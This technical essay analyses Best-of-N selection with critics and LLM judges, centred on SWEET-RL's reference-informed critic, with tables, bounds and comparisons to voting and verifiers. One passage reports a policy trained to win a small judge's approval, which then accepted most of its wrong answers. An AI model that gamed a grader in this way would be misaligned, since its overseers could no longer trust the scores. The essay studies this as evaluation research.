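| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWEET-RL | Yes | Pairs of conversations | Average log-probability ratio |
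| SWEET-RL without the reference | No | Pairs of conversations | Average log-probability ratio |
| LLM judge | Yes | None for this task | Compares messages in pairs |
| Value function | Yes | Success or failure of conversations | Predicted chance of success |

All four critics use language models of about the same size. The LLM judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, and the value function is the same model with a classification layer on top.

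The plot shows results for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32, with four percentages printed on it: 28.5%, 34.2%, 37.3% and 44.3%. These are probably all results for SWEET-RL's critic, at N = 2, 4, 8 and 32, rather than one final result for each of the four critics. There are four points after N = 1, the percentages rise in the same order, and the neighboring plot labels each point on its curves. On either reading, the 44.3% is for SWEET-RL's critic, because its curve was the highest. The paper describes the other three critics' results in words.

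Read this way, SWEET-RL's critic nearly doubled the policy's success rate:

| N | Success | Change from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.4% | – |
| 2 | 28.5% | +6.1 points |
| 4 | 34.2% | +5.7 points |
| 8 | 37.3% | +3.1 points |
| 32 | 44.3% | +7.0 points, for a fourfold increase in N |

The curve was still rising at N = 32, with no sign of over-optimization. The total gain was 21.9 points and conversations last at most ten rounds, so the selected messages must have had an average advantage of at least about 2.2 points per round.

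Zhou and colleagues report a "huge performance gap" between this critic and the version without the reference. The LLM judge made only a limited improvement on the policy's 22.4%. The value function also failed to match SWEET-RL's critic as N grew.

### Which differences explain the gaps

The two SWEET-RL critics have the same form and training objective, and differ only in whether they see the reference solution. The gap between their results is therefore evidence of how much the reference helps a critic of this kind.

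The other comparisons change more than one thing. The value function is also given the reference, but it differs from SWEET-RL's critic in its output layer and training loss. It also predicts the chance of success instead of the advantage. That difference alone cannot explain the gap, because accurate predictions of either would give the same ranking.

The loss may matter more than the output layer. SWEET-RL's critic learns by comparing two conversations about the same task, so the task's difficulty cancels out. A value function can reduce its loss just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, as the PPO critics probably did. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that value functions may generalize poorly to unseen tasks, but the experiment does not show whether the output layer or the loss was responsible.

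The LLM judge had no training for the task. Its weak result shows that access to the reference solution is not enough for good selection, but not that LLM judges in general select poorly. This judge had only 8 billion parameters, and on JETTS, small judges were much worse selectors than large ones. A stronger judge with the same reference might have done far better.

Another complication is that all four critics judge the policy's final program as well as its questions. A critic with the reference can compare each candidate program with the correct one, which is a different skill from recognizing a useful question. The critics also influence when the conversation ends, because the candidates at a given turn may include both questions and finished programs. The group presents the experiment as a test of credit assignment, but some of the gain may come from checking code at the end. To separate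 the two, the experiment could be run with the critic choosing only the questions and the policy submitting its first program.

### The symmetry example

Zhou and colleagues found that the LLM judge gave too much weight to the length and format of a message and too little to whether it would help solve the task. Their example is a function that finds symmetric objects in a list. After one exchange with the user, the policy had two candidate messages. The first contained two numbered, rather confusing questions about objects symmetric across several axes. The second was a question about whether the returned list should contain duplicates.

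| Critic | First message | Second message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | Preferred | – |
| Value function | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| SWEET-RL | −80.8 | −32.4 |

The group considers the second message better because the agent needs to know how the function treats duplicates. Only SWEET-RL's critic ranked it higher. The value function's 97% is also hard to believe as a probability, because the policy solves fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

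Length and format are a plausible explanation, but this example is weak evidence for it. The judge's written verdict praised the relevance of the first message's questions and did not mention their length or layout. The paper does not report how often the judge picked the longer message, or whether its choice changed when both messages had the same format. The SWEET-RL researchers also did not finish the conversation many times from each message, as the VinePPO researchers did with reasoning steps, so the SWEET-RL claim that the second question was better depends on the researchers' own reading of the task.

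SWEET-RL's scores in the example are puzzling too. An average log-probability ratio of −80.8 would mean that training had made a typical token about e⁸¹ times less probable, which is not credible. The scores look more like totals over all the tokens. The first message is roughly two and a half times as long as the second, and its score is about two and a half times as far below zero. If the scores are totals, rather than averages multiplied by some constant, length alone could explain the critic's preference.

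### Missing uncertainty and missing baselines

The Best-of-N plot has no error bars, and the paper does not give the number of tasks or repeated runs behind each point. If every point used all 1,000 test tasks, its standard error would be between 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points. The rise from 22.4% to 44.3% would then be far too large to be due to chance, but the step from 34.2% to 37.3% might be due to chance. These standard errors cover only the sampling of tasks. Retraining each critic from a different random seed could also shift its whole curve, by an amount the paper does not report.

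The experiment also has no oracle curve, so we can't calculate recovery. An oracle would take a lot of compute, because it would need many continuations from each of up to 32 candidates at every turn.

The description of the LLM judge's procedure is also incomplete. The judge compares messages in pairs, and comparing every pair of 32 candidates would take 496 comparisons. A knockout tournament would take only 31, but one mistake could eliminate the best message. The paper does not specify which method the group used, or whether it swapped the order of the two messages to check for a bias toward the first.

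The results also depend on the simulated user. Zhou and colleagues say in their code's instructions that people with less computing power can replace the 70-billion-parameter user with an 8-billion-parameter one, but warn that the results may differ from the paper's.

### Policies trained with these critics

The group also trained policies with several critics and tested them in ordinary conversations, with one message per turn and no critic choosing between candidates.

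| Training method | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Same critic in the Best-of-N test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 34.2% | 22.4% | – |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 40.9% | 28.2% | No critic |
| Multi-Turn DPO | 48.0% | 34.4% | No critic |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8% | 40.4% | Yes |
| SWEET-RL without the reference | 44.0% | 31.2% | Yes |
| SWEET-RL with a regression head | 45.3% | 36.2% | No |
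| SWEET-RL without length normalization | 4.2% | 3.6% | No |

Rejection fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate successful conversations. Multi-Turn DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse conversations, without a critic.

SWEET-RL's policy solved 40.4% of the tasks, the same share as GPT-4o. Removing the reference from the critic lowered this share by 9.2 percentage points, much more than chance variation between samples of 1,000 tasks. The policy then scored 3.2 points below the one from Multi-Turn DPO, though that difference could be chance. This makes sense because, without the reference, the critic's training is very similar to Multi-Turn DPO. In both cases, training adjusts a language model's token probabilities to separate better conversations from worse ones. SWEET-RL then uses that model as a critic for a second model, which adds no new information.

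The regression head is a new output layer that produces a number from the average of the model's internal representations. It lowered success by 4.2 points compared with the standard critic, a drop near the limit of what chance could explain. The resulting policy still solved slightly more tasks than the Multi-Turn DPO policy, although it passed fewer individual tests.

Only two of these critics, SWEET-RL's critic with and without the reference solution, also appear in the Best-of-N test. The one with the reference did better in both tests. The regression-head critic and the value function both use a new output layer, but the value function learns to predict success from individual conversations, while the regression head is another way of expressing the advantage. The paper reports no policy trained with the value function or the LLM judge, and no Best-of-N curve for the critics with a regression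 head or without length normalization. With only one pair of critics in both tests, it provides little evidence on whether Best-of-N results predict training results.

Best-of-N selection and training also use the critic's ranking differently. At N = 32, the selected message comes from the top tenth of the ranking about 97% of the time. Training picks its preferred message at random from the top half of 16 candidates, so it depends less on whether the critic can identify the best one. A critic that ranks a few badly overrated messages at the top could do poorly at N = 32 and still provide useful training pairs.

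With 3,000 recorded conversations, SWEET-RL's policy solved 27.6% of tasks, fewer than the 30.6% for Multi-Turn DPO. With 9,000, it solved 41.6%, against 30.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score with less data to the amount of data needed to train a reliable critic. SWEET-RL also improved a stronger policy, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from 35.0% of tasks solved to 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for Multi-Turn DPO. All the training conversations in that experiment came from the weaker 8-billion-parameter model.

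The other half of ColBench, in which the agent designs a web page, has no Best-of-N comparison. It scores the agent's page by how similar an image of it is to an image of the reference page. SWEET-RL's pages beat GPT-4o's on 48.2% of tasks, compared with 42.8% for Multi-Turn DPO's. Because the reference is a web page, the critic was a vision-language model. SWEET-RL beat Multi-Turn DPO here even though its critic used a regression head, the kind of output layer that did worse in the programming experiment.

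The trained policy's 40.4% and the critic's 44.3% at N = 32 are close, but the policy solves new tasks from the conversation alone, while the critic needs the correct program for each task before it can choose a message. According to the plot's caption, the Best-of-N curve "is different from test-time scaling curve" because SWEET-RL's critic uses training-time information.

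## Why curves from judges with extra information do not show test-time scaling

A test-time scaling curve predicts how often a system will succeed on new tasks if its user applies more computation to each one. The prediction holds only if every part of the system can run on a new task. SWEET-RL's critic cannot, because it needs a reference solution and a new task has none. The upper end of the critic's Best-of-N curve therefore describes a system that no user could run, however much computation they had. Zhou and colleagues use the critic only during training.

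Some users do have a reference, but then the policy can read it as well as the critic. A company moving an old program to a new language, for example, could give the old program to both, and the policy might write the new one at the first attempt. The SWEET-RL experiment depends on the critic seeing something the policy does not, and there is little reason to hide the reference from the policy when users have it.

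### Eight equally likely options

Suppose a user wants one of eight options, all equally likely, and the prompt gives no hint of which. Each candidate names one option at random. A judge that is told which option the user wants succeeds whenever at least one of the N candidates names it, which happens with probability 1 − (7/8)^N.

| N | Judge that knows the option | Any judge that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
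| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 88.2% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 98.6% | 12.5% |

The last column is the same for a judge of any size, training or thinking time, because the judge sees only the prompt and the candidates, and neither contains any information about what the user wants. In use, 32 times the computation would not raise success at all, though someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that it raises success from 12.5% to 98.6%.

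Real preferences are rarely this even. If 40% of users want the same option, a judge that has learned this can reach 40% accuracy by choosing that option whenever it appears among the candidates. Its accuracy can't exceed the probability of the most likely option given the information it has.

### When the policy can ask

Now suppose the policy can ask the user which option they want. It asks 20% of the time and otherwise guesses, naming each option 10% of the time. A guess ends the conversation. After asking, the policy succeeds only 90% of the time, because the reply is sometimes unclear.

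A perfect critic without access to the correct option assigns a Q-value of 0.90 to asking and 0.125 to every guess. A perfect critic with access to it assigns 1 to the right guess, 0.90 to asking and 0 to a wrong guess. Both sets of values are correct given each critic's information, but choosing the highest value favors asking under the first critic and the right guess under the second.

| N | Success, option known | Asks, option known | Success, option unknown | Asks, option unknown |
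| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 32.0% | 40.4% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 37.3% | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 3.4% | 89.9% | 99.9% |

At N = 32, the critic that is given the option hardly ever selects the question, because at least one candidate usually contains a correct guess. Its curve is the higher of the two, but it comes from selecting guesses, and guessing would fail seven times out of eight in use. The other critic's curve shows real test-time scaling. It rises because a larger pool is more likely to contain the question, and asking it gets the missing information from the user.

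A good critic for a deployed agent should therefore reward asking above guessing. Training can still extract that lesson from a critic that knows the answer. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove for Q-values the averaging rule that SWEET-RL's theorem uses for advantages. If h is the history that the policy sees and c is the hidden information, then

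Q(h, a) = E[Q(h, a, c)],

where the average is over the values of c compatible with h. In the example, a given guess is worth 1 for one option and 0 for the other seven, which averages to 0.125.

Best-of-N takes the maximum before it averages. For candidates a₁, …, a_N,

E[maxᵢ Q(h, aᵢ, c)] ≥ maxᵢ E[Q(h, aᵢ, c)] = maxᵢ Q(h, aᵢ).

The left side is the expected success when a perfect critic that sees c selects one message and the policy then continues alone. The right side is the expected success when the critic sees only h. The two are equal only if the same candidate is best for every possible c. Otherwise, the difference is the value of knowing c before choosing, and no deployed critic can achieve that gain from the same candidates.

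A critic that sees the hidden information cannot reward asking a question unless it also sees the history. Baisero and Amato illustrate this with Heaven-Hell, a navigation task in which an agent reaches a fork between heaven and hell. A priest elsewhere can tell the agent which side is which. A critic that sees only the current state of the world gives the fork the same value whether or not the agent has visited the priest, so it gives the visit no credit. On both versions of the task, with 20 training runs for each method, only the agent whose critic saw both the history and the hidden state learned to succeed.

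Some training methods reward information directly. In *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents that read evidence over several turns, the reward for an intermediate turn is

Δₜ = log p(y* | q, e up to and including turn t) − log p(y* | q, e before turn t),

where q is the question, e is the evidence, y* is the true answer and p is the probability according to a frozen language model. With eight options, a clear reply from the user raises the probability of the right one from 1/8 to nearly 1, a gain of about three bits. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a similar signal that uses the policy's own probability of the true answer. Both signals need that answer, so they are tools for training. *InfoPO* (2026) instead masks the user's feedback and measures how much the feedback changes the agent's next action. That would reward a question for getting a useful reply, but also for getting an irrelevant one that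 happens to change what the agent does, and the method combines this reward with the final result.

### How many bits a selection can carry

Selection can itself pass hidden information to the policy. A simple bound on the amount, derived here rather than taken from the SWEET-RL paper, follows from counting the critic's possible choices. The policy writes its N candidates without seeing the reference. Once they exist, the critic's only influence is which one it picks, and a choice among N carries at most log₂ N bits. In symbols, if J is the position of the selected candidate,

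I(c; J | h, a₁, …, a_N) ≤ log₂ N,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. At N = 32 the limit is 5 bits a turn, and over ten turns it is 50 bits. The user's replies add more, but they would do so in use as well.

Fifty bits can distinguish about 10¹⁵ possibilities. Suppose the free period in the library task is between zero and seven days and the maximum fine is one of 16 amounts. Specifying both takes only 7 bits. One candidate message might say, "I'll assume that the first three days are free." If the critic picks it because it matches the reference, the correct detail is now in the conversation, although the librarian never mentioned it.

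The actual amount is usually well below the limit. In the eight-option example, a choice among eight candidates could carry all three bits needed to identify the option, but only if each candidate named a different one. Random guesses often repeat, so the selected answer carries about 1.1 bits about the option. SWEET-RL's training does not reward the critic for using its choices as a code, and the paper does not measure how much of the gain arises this way. Counting the correct details in the final programs that neither the task description nor the user supplied would give a rough estimate, although some would be lucky guesses by the policy.

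### What different judges can see

The information available to a judge ranges from what the policy sees to the true result.

| What the judge sees | Example | Can it select on a new task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt and the conversation | SWEET-RL's critic without the reference | Yes |
| The result of each candidate action | The ALFWorld critic that scored next situations | Only if the agent can try actions in a copy of the environment, or predict their results |
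| A reference solution | SWEET-RL's critic | No |
| The true outcome | Oracle selection | Only if an exact checker is available |

A perfect critic can ignore information it does not need, so adding information never lowers its curve. Real critics do not always manage this, as the weak result of SWEET-RL's LLM judge showed.

*CriticSearch* (2025) gives its critic the correct answer and the agent's complete search, and the critic then labels each action good or bad. This hindsight helps assign credit, but the critic could not choose between actions in the middle of a search, because the rest of the search would not have happened yet.

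Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that a deployed system usually cannot reach pass@N, because it must return one answer and has no verifier that can identify a correct one. Formal proofs are one exception. A proof checker works on new theorems as well as old ones, so pass@N for formal proofs does show test-time scaling.

In programming, selecting among candidate programs by running tests may or may not be oracle selection, depending on which tests are used. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares selection rules that use a problem's public tests, its private tests, or both. A solver can see the public tests, so selection with them is possible in practice. Both sets together define correctness in the study, so selection with both is oracle selection.

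### Missing answers and uncomputed answers

In the eight-option example, the prompt does not determine the answer, and more computation cannot supply a fact that is missing from everything the judge has seen or learned. A math problem does determine its answer, so a judge could in principle work it out, and more computation may help it do so.

The reference programs in ColBench contain both information that a critic lacks and information that it could compute. A critic has no information about whether the librarian wants a maximum fine until somebody asks, but it can compute whether a program applies that maximum correctly by reasoning through the code or running it. Both kinds of information contribute to the gap between SWEET-RL's two critics, and the published curves do not separate their effects.

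A solved Sudoku grid is a clear example of extra information that a critic could compute. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to fill in one cell per turn, with a value function predicting its success. In one version, the value function also saw the solved grid. The puzzle determines that grid, so showing it adds no information in the strict sense. But the value function that saw it explained more of the variation in rewards, and the policy trained with that value function earned higher rewards. The improvement was the largest in their four experiments, which also covered other reasoning puzzles and predicting what programs do.

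Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that without the grid, the value function has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. They also warn that extra information helps only a model that can learn to use it, and that too much context may make its predictions worse. They used the value functions only to reduce noise in training, so the experiment does not show how well either version would select moves.

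Baisero and Amato had already proposed a similar explanation for critics in general. They argue that the true state helps a critic mainly as a convenient summary of the history, and conjecture that a different state, drawn at random from those compatible with the history, might work just as well.

A system can sometimes compute a substitute for the reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an agent has correctly filled in a tool-call argument, such as a date or an account number. Its method, DEREF, works out the expected value from the full history before looking at the agent's candidate, then gives that value to the judge. This improved the overall AUROC of all six judges across three benchmarks without changing the judges. DEREF used only the history, so it could run on a new task.

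The questions about perovskite solar cells in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), by contrast, asked for statistics of a particular dataset, which a judge cannot work out from the question alone. Without the answer key, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and a 14-billion-parameter one accepted 45.7%. Their agreement with the key, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.112 and 0.087, so the larger judge was no better overall. Claude Opus reached 0.557, although it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. A judge's training can supply facts that the prompt does not, and Claude Opus may have recognized implausible values or known some of the underlying research.

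The extra information can also be wrong. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserted a misleading sentence into the descriptions of programming tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. A model then wrote 64 candidate programs for each task, and the system selected one using tests that a model had written from the same description. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the benchmark HumanEval+.

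| | Original description | Misleading description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Selected from 64 | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| Oracle selection from 64 | 90.5% | 84.0% |

Sixty-four candidates written from the misleading description did worse than one candidate written from the original. The false sentence affected the tests as well as the programs, and the share of tests whose inputs contradicted it fell by 18.9 percentage points. When He and colleagues kept the same candidates and removed the false sentence only from the prompts for the tests, the system chose a wrong program over a correct one less often. Adding more tests or candidates from the same misled system recovered little of the loss, while a separate check designed not to rely on the false sentence recovered more.

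### Judges as hidden solvers

If a judge has no reference, its ability to grade may depend on its ability to solve the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this idea into a model with three assumptions:

1. The judge forms its own answer, without being influenced by the candidate. This answer is right with probability c, the judge's competence.
2. If the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 possible answers.
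3. The judge accepts the candidate if the two answers match.

A correct candidate matches the judge's answer with probability c. A wrong candidate matches it with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), because the judge has to make the same mistake. The area under the judge's ROC curve is therefore

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

The judge is better than chance only if c is greater than 1/k. In the eight-option example, a judge without the hidden information has c = 1/8, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and a flat Best-of-N curve. A judge with the reference has c = 1 and an AUC of 1, so its curve is pass@N. For free-text answers, where k is large, the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, so recovery at N = 2 approaches c.

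The model also implies a limit on accuracy at large N. Suppose the judge works out one answer per problem and the policy sometimes produces that answer. With enough candidates, one will match the judge's answer, and the judge will select it. Accuracy therefore tends to c, the accuracy the judge could have reached by answering the questions itself. More computation helps if it raises c, but generating more candidates cannot raise accuracy past c.

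Chen and colleagues treat their formula as an upper bound. Random noise in the scores pulls the AUC toward 0.5. A judge's tendency to make the same mistakes as the policy also lowers the AUC and can push it below 0.5. The formula applies to questions with a single right answer that the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. It underestimates a judge when checking is easier than solving. For example, someone who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits.

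To test the bound, the group measured how often two Claude models answered questions correctly on their own and how well they graded answers from a Claude Haiku policy.

| Task | Judge | Competence | Upper bound on AUC | Observed AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research math, five options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
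| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The bound held in four of the five cases. The exception is weak evidence against it, because the science figures pool answers from different questions. On factual questions, pooling would have raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. Haiku may also have graded better than it answered, since reading a candidate's reasoning can help a judge solve the question.

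The group repeated the test with four judges from other developers. On research math, the judges' competence ranged from 8% to 21% and their AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, competence ranged from 33% to 80% and AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. Two judges exceeded the bound on factual questions, but these figures also pool different questions. The results support the broad claim that judges without references grade poorly where they cannot solve the problems, but they are too rough to confirm the exact formula.

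They also show that "computable" has to mean computable by the judge in question. The answer to each math problem followed from the problem itself, yet Sonnet was no better than chance at grading them. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, ran out of its token budget on 75% of the math problems. A larger budget might have improved its grading, but no budget would help in the eight-option example.

### Solving before judging

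Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a judge does better if it has to produce its own answer first. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded wrong answers to grade-school math problems. The answers came from a policy trained to win that same model's approval. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to recompute the solution before scoring, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer.

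The judge had no reference in either case. It could solve about 93% of these problems but did not use that ability when it scored the candidates directly. Zhou proves that if a judge's answer is independent of the candidate and it accepts only exact matches, its rate of accepting wrong answers cannot exceed its own error rate. That limit is about 7% here, but the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so seeing the candidate influenced it.

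Zhou then tried the method with Best-of-N selection on 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and hidden tests gave the true score. With the same small model as judge, the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% at N = 1 to 29% at N = 16. The gap between the share the judge accepted and the share that passed grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points.

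The table shows the values Zhou reports for this gap at N = 16, with judges of different sizes. Writing a solution first meant sketching an algorithm in one version and writing a complete program in the other.

| Judge | Scores directly | Sketches a solution first | Writes a program first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4 billion | – | 0.308 | – |
| 8 billion | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
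| 14 billion | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

For the 8-billion-parameter judge, solving first reduced the gap by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew slightly, perhaps by chance. These results fit the hidden-solver model, in which the benefit of solving first depends on the judge's competence.

However, the evidence on selection is indirect. The gap measures how far a judge overstates the quality of the programs it selects, not how many of them are correct, so a stricter judge could have a smaller gap without selecting better programs. The experiment shows that when the judge can solve the problem, extra computation can replace some of what a reference would provide. It does not show how much of the informed Best-of-N curve that computation would recover.

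### What the informed curve is good for

A developer training a policy has the reference solutions for the training tasks, so the critic only needs to tell good messages from bad ones when it sees the reference. A Best-of-N curve from the informed critic is a reasonable test of this. If the curve stays flat although the candidates differ in quality, the critic cannot rank them even with the reference.

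A critic can still produce a high curve by recognizing lucky guesses, as in the example above, so an experimenter has to look at what it selected to find out whether it favors good questions.

Comparing curves from the same kind of critic with and without the reference shows how much the reference helps that critic, as with SWEET-RL's two versions. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses a similar design for judging factual claims, with the same panel of judges voting with and without a trusted reference. It treats the result with the reference as a best case, not as an explanation of why references help.

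A reference program helps a critic little if the critic can already work out most of its contents, and not at all if the critic cannot understand code. An experimenter could add a third curve by removing the reference but letting the critic reason for longer, run code or solve the task first. This would help separate information the critic lacks from information it could compute but hasn't. If the third curve rose toward the curve for the critic with the reference, the critic could compute some of what the reference gave it. In the eight-option example without questions, the third curve would stay at 12.5%.

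## What test-time scaling experiments measure when the critic can be deployed

If a critic uses only information available on a new task, its Best-of-N curve describes a system that someone could run. The curve still doesn't show how well that system performs with a given amount of computation, because N counts candidates, and some candidates take more computation than others. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran two language models as coding agents on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Attempts averaged 3.15 million tokens with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 0.64 million with Qwen 3.6 27B. Best-of-8 would therefore take about 25 million tokens per task with Nemotron and 5 million with Qwen.

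The critic costs something too. A reward model that reads an answer and outputs a number adds little, but an LLM judge that reasons before scoring can write more text than the policy did. The total cost per task is roughly

cost = N × g + J × v,

where g is the average cost of generating a candidate, J is the number of judging calls and v is the average cost of a call. A judge that scores every candidate three times makes 3N calls, and one that compares every pair makes N(N − 1)/2.

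The policy could instead use the same budget to reason longer about a single answer, or to write more answers and take a vote.

### Redrawing a curve against total cost

In the earlier example, the policy solves 30% of problems, and the critic passes 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose that generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and that the critic writes a long check of each candidate, using 2 more units. Best-of-N then takes 3N units. A quicker critic uses only 0.1 units per candidate, but it passes 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones.

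Plotted against N, the slow critic is always ahead after N = 1. At N = 2, for example, its accuracy is 44.7% and the quick critic's is 40.5%. To redraw the curves against cost, give both critics the same budget and let each use the largest N it can afford:

| Budget | Slow critic | Quick critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 units | 44.7% (N = 2) | 51.2% (N = 5) |
| 12 units | 58.5% (N = 4) | 53.2% (N = 10) |
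| 24 units | 65.0% (N = 8) | 53.3% (N = 21) |

Now the curves cross. With 6 units, the quick critic gives better results because it has five candidates to choose from. With 12 units, it has almost reached its limit, its precision of 53.3%, and the slow critic overtakes it. Using either critic may not be the best use of the compute. If a single attempt six times as long were right 55% of the time, it would beat both critics at 6 units.

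### Majority voting at the same budget

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a generative verifier, a critic that writes out a check of a solution before judging it. In the main experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A fine-tuned copy checked each solution up to 32 times, and the average verdict was the solution's score.

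For S solutions with V checks each, the group measured cost as

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. They set λ to 2, because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. Voting needs no checks, so its cost is just S.

Comparing the two methods at the same number of solutions makes the verifier look efficient because it leaves out the computation used for checking. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each of those solutions takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of computation, so the total is about 16 times that of voting. When the group compared the methods by total computation and varied the number of checks, the verifier still needed 8 times as much to match voting. With 128 times as much, it did 3.8% better than voting's best result, a gain of at most five of the 128 problems.

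The pattern was the same for other models and harder problems, though the ratios varied widely:

| Policy and problems | Cost of matching voting | Cost of the reported gain | Gain over voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

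These ratios are approximate, since the formula uses token limits instead of measured lengths and ignores the computation needed to read each solution. They also depend on the verifier. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than a model that was only prompted, so better critics could make checking worthwhile at smaller compute budgets.

Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and it can't return a correct answer that is rarer than a wrong one. It also requires answers that match exactly, which rules it out for most programs, summaries and messages.

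For compute budgets large enough to justify a verifier, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. A budget ten times as large should therefore go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks of each.

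### Fewer candidates and longer evaluation

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a different equal-budget comparison, between critics that output a score directly and critics that reason first. To keep the total computation comparable, the direct critics chose among 64 candidates and the reasoning critics among only 8.

In the version that used the most compute, a reasoning model wrote a separate assessment of each step in a candidate and another of the candidate as a whole. The final score weighted the steps and the whole equally. Candidates had about ten steps on average, so choosing among eight of them took nearly 90 assessments.

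The table gives average accuracy over three policies and seven benchmarks, mostly in math. A single candidate was right 38.2% of the time.

| Critic | N = 8 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model, 32B, steps and whole | 52.0% | – |
| Reasoning model, 32B, whole only | 51.1% | – |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Skywork outcome reward model, 27B | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| RLHFlow process reward model, 8B, Mistral version | 39.4% | 35.5% |

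The reasoning critics lead by 4.3 to 6.6 points in the paper's introduction, but they lead the best direct critic by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. For a similar run at N = 8, the paper's 96% confidence interval extends about 4 points in each direction, although a comparison on the same problems should be somewhat more precise.

The last row is better evidence for spending money on the critic. With 64 candidates, the weakest critic did worse than a random pick, so the extra candidates cost more and lowered accuracy.

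The main comparison did not include majority voting, so it is evidence about how to divide a budget between generating candidates and judging them, but not about whether voting would have done better on the same budget. Singhi and colleagues suggest that voting would often do better when the budget is small.

### More rounds of self-evaluation

A policy can also judge its own candidates, and a user can run as many rounds of judging as they like. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) studied how much those rounds help. Recent models could still gain a lot from selection. On the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, according to the paper, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 13.0 points higher when it needs only one success in five attempts than when it gets a single attempt.

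Their analysis starts from pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. Let p be the probability that the judging procedure scores the wrong candidate at least as high as the correct one. This error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p = 0.5, each is 0.25. If p = 0.95, the squared bias is 0.90 and the variance only 0.05, because the judge is consistent but nearly always wrong.

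Suppose a judge's scores are noisy, and over many rounds it would give a correct solution an average of 6 and a wrong one an average of 7. After one round, the correct solution may score higher by luck, but after 100 rounds the averages have settled and the wrong solution almost always wins. If the averages were reversed, extra rounds would make the right order more certain. More rounds therefore reduce variance. They also reduce bias at first, as the judge settles on the right order for the pairs it gets right on average, but they can't correct the pairs it gets wrong on average.

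The experiments fit this account. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each judged 128 of their own candidates per problem in math, programming and puzzles. In each round of the judging method, SCORPIO, the candidates are shuffled into groups of four and the model scores the candidates in each group together. SCORPIO then averages each candidate's scores across rounds. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance fell by 19–28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

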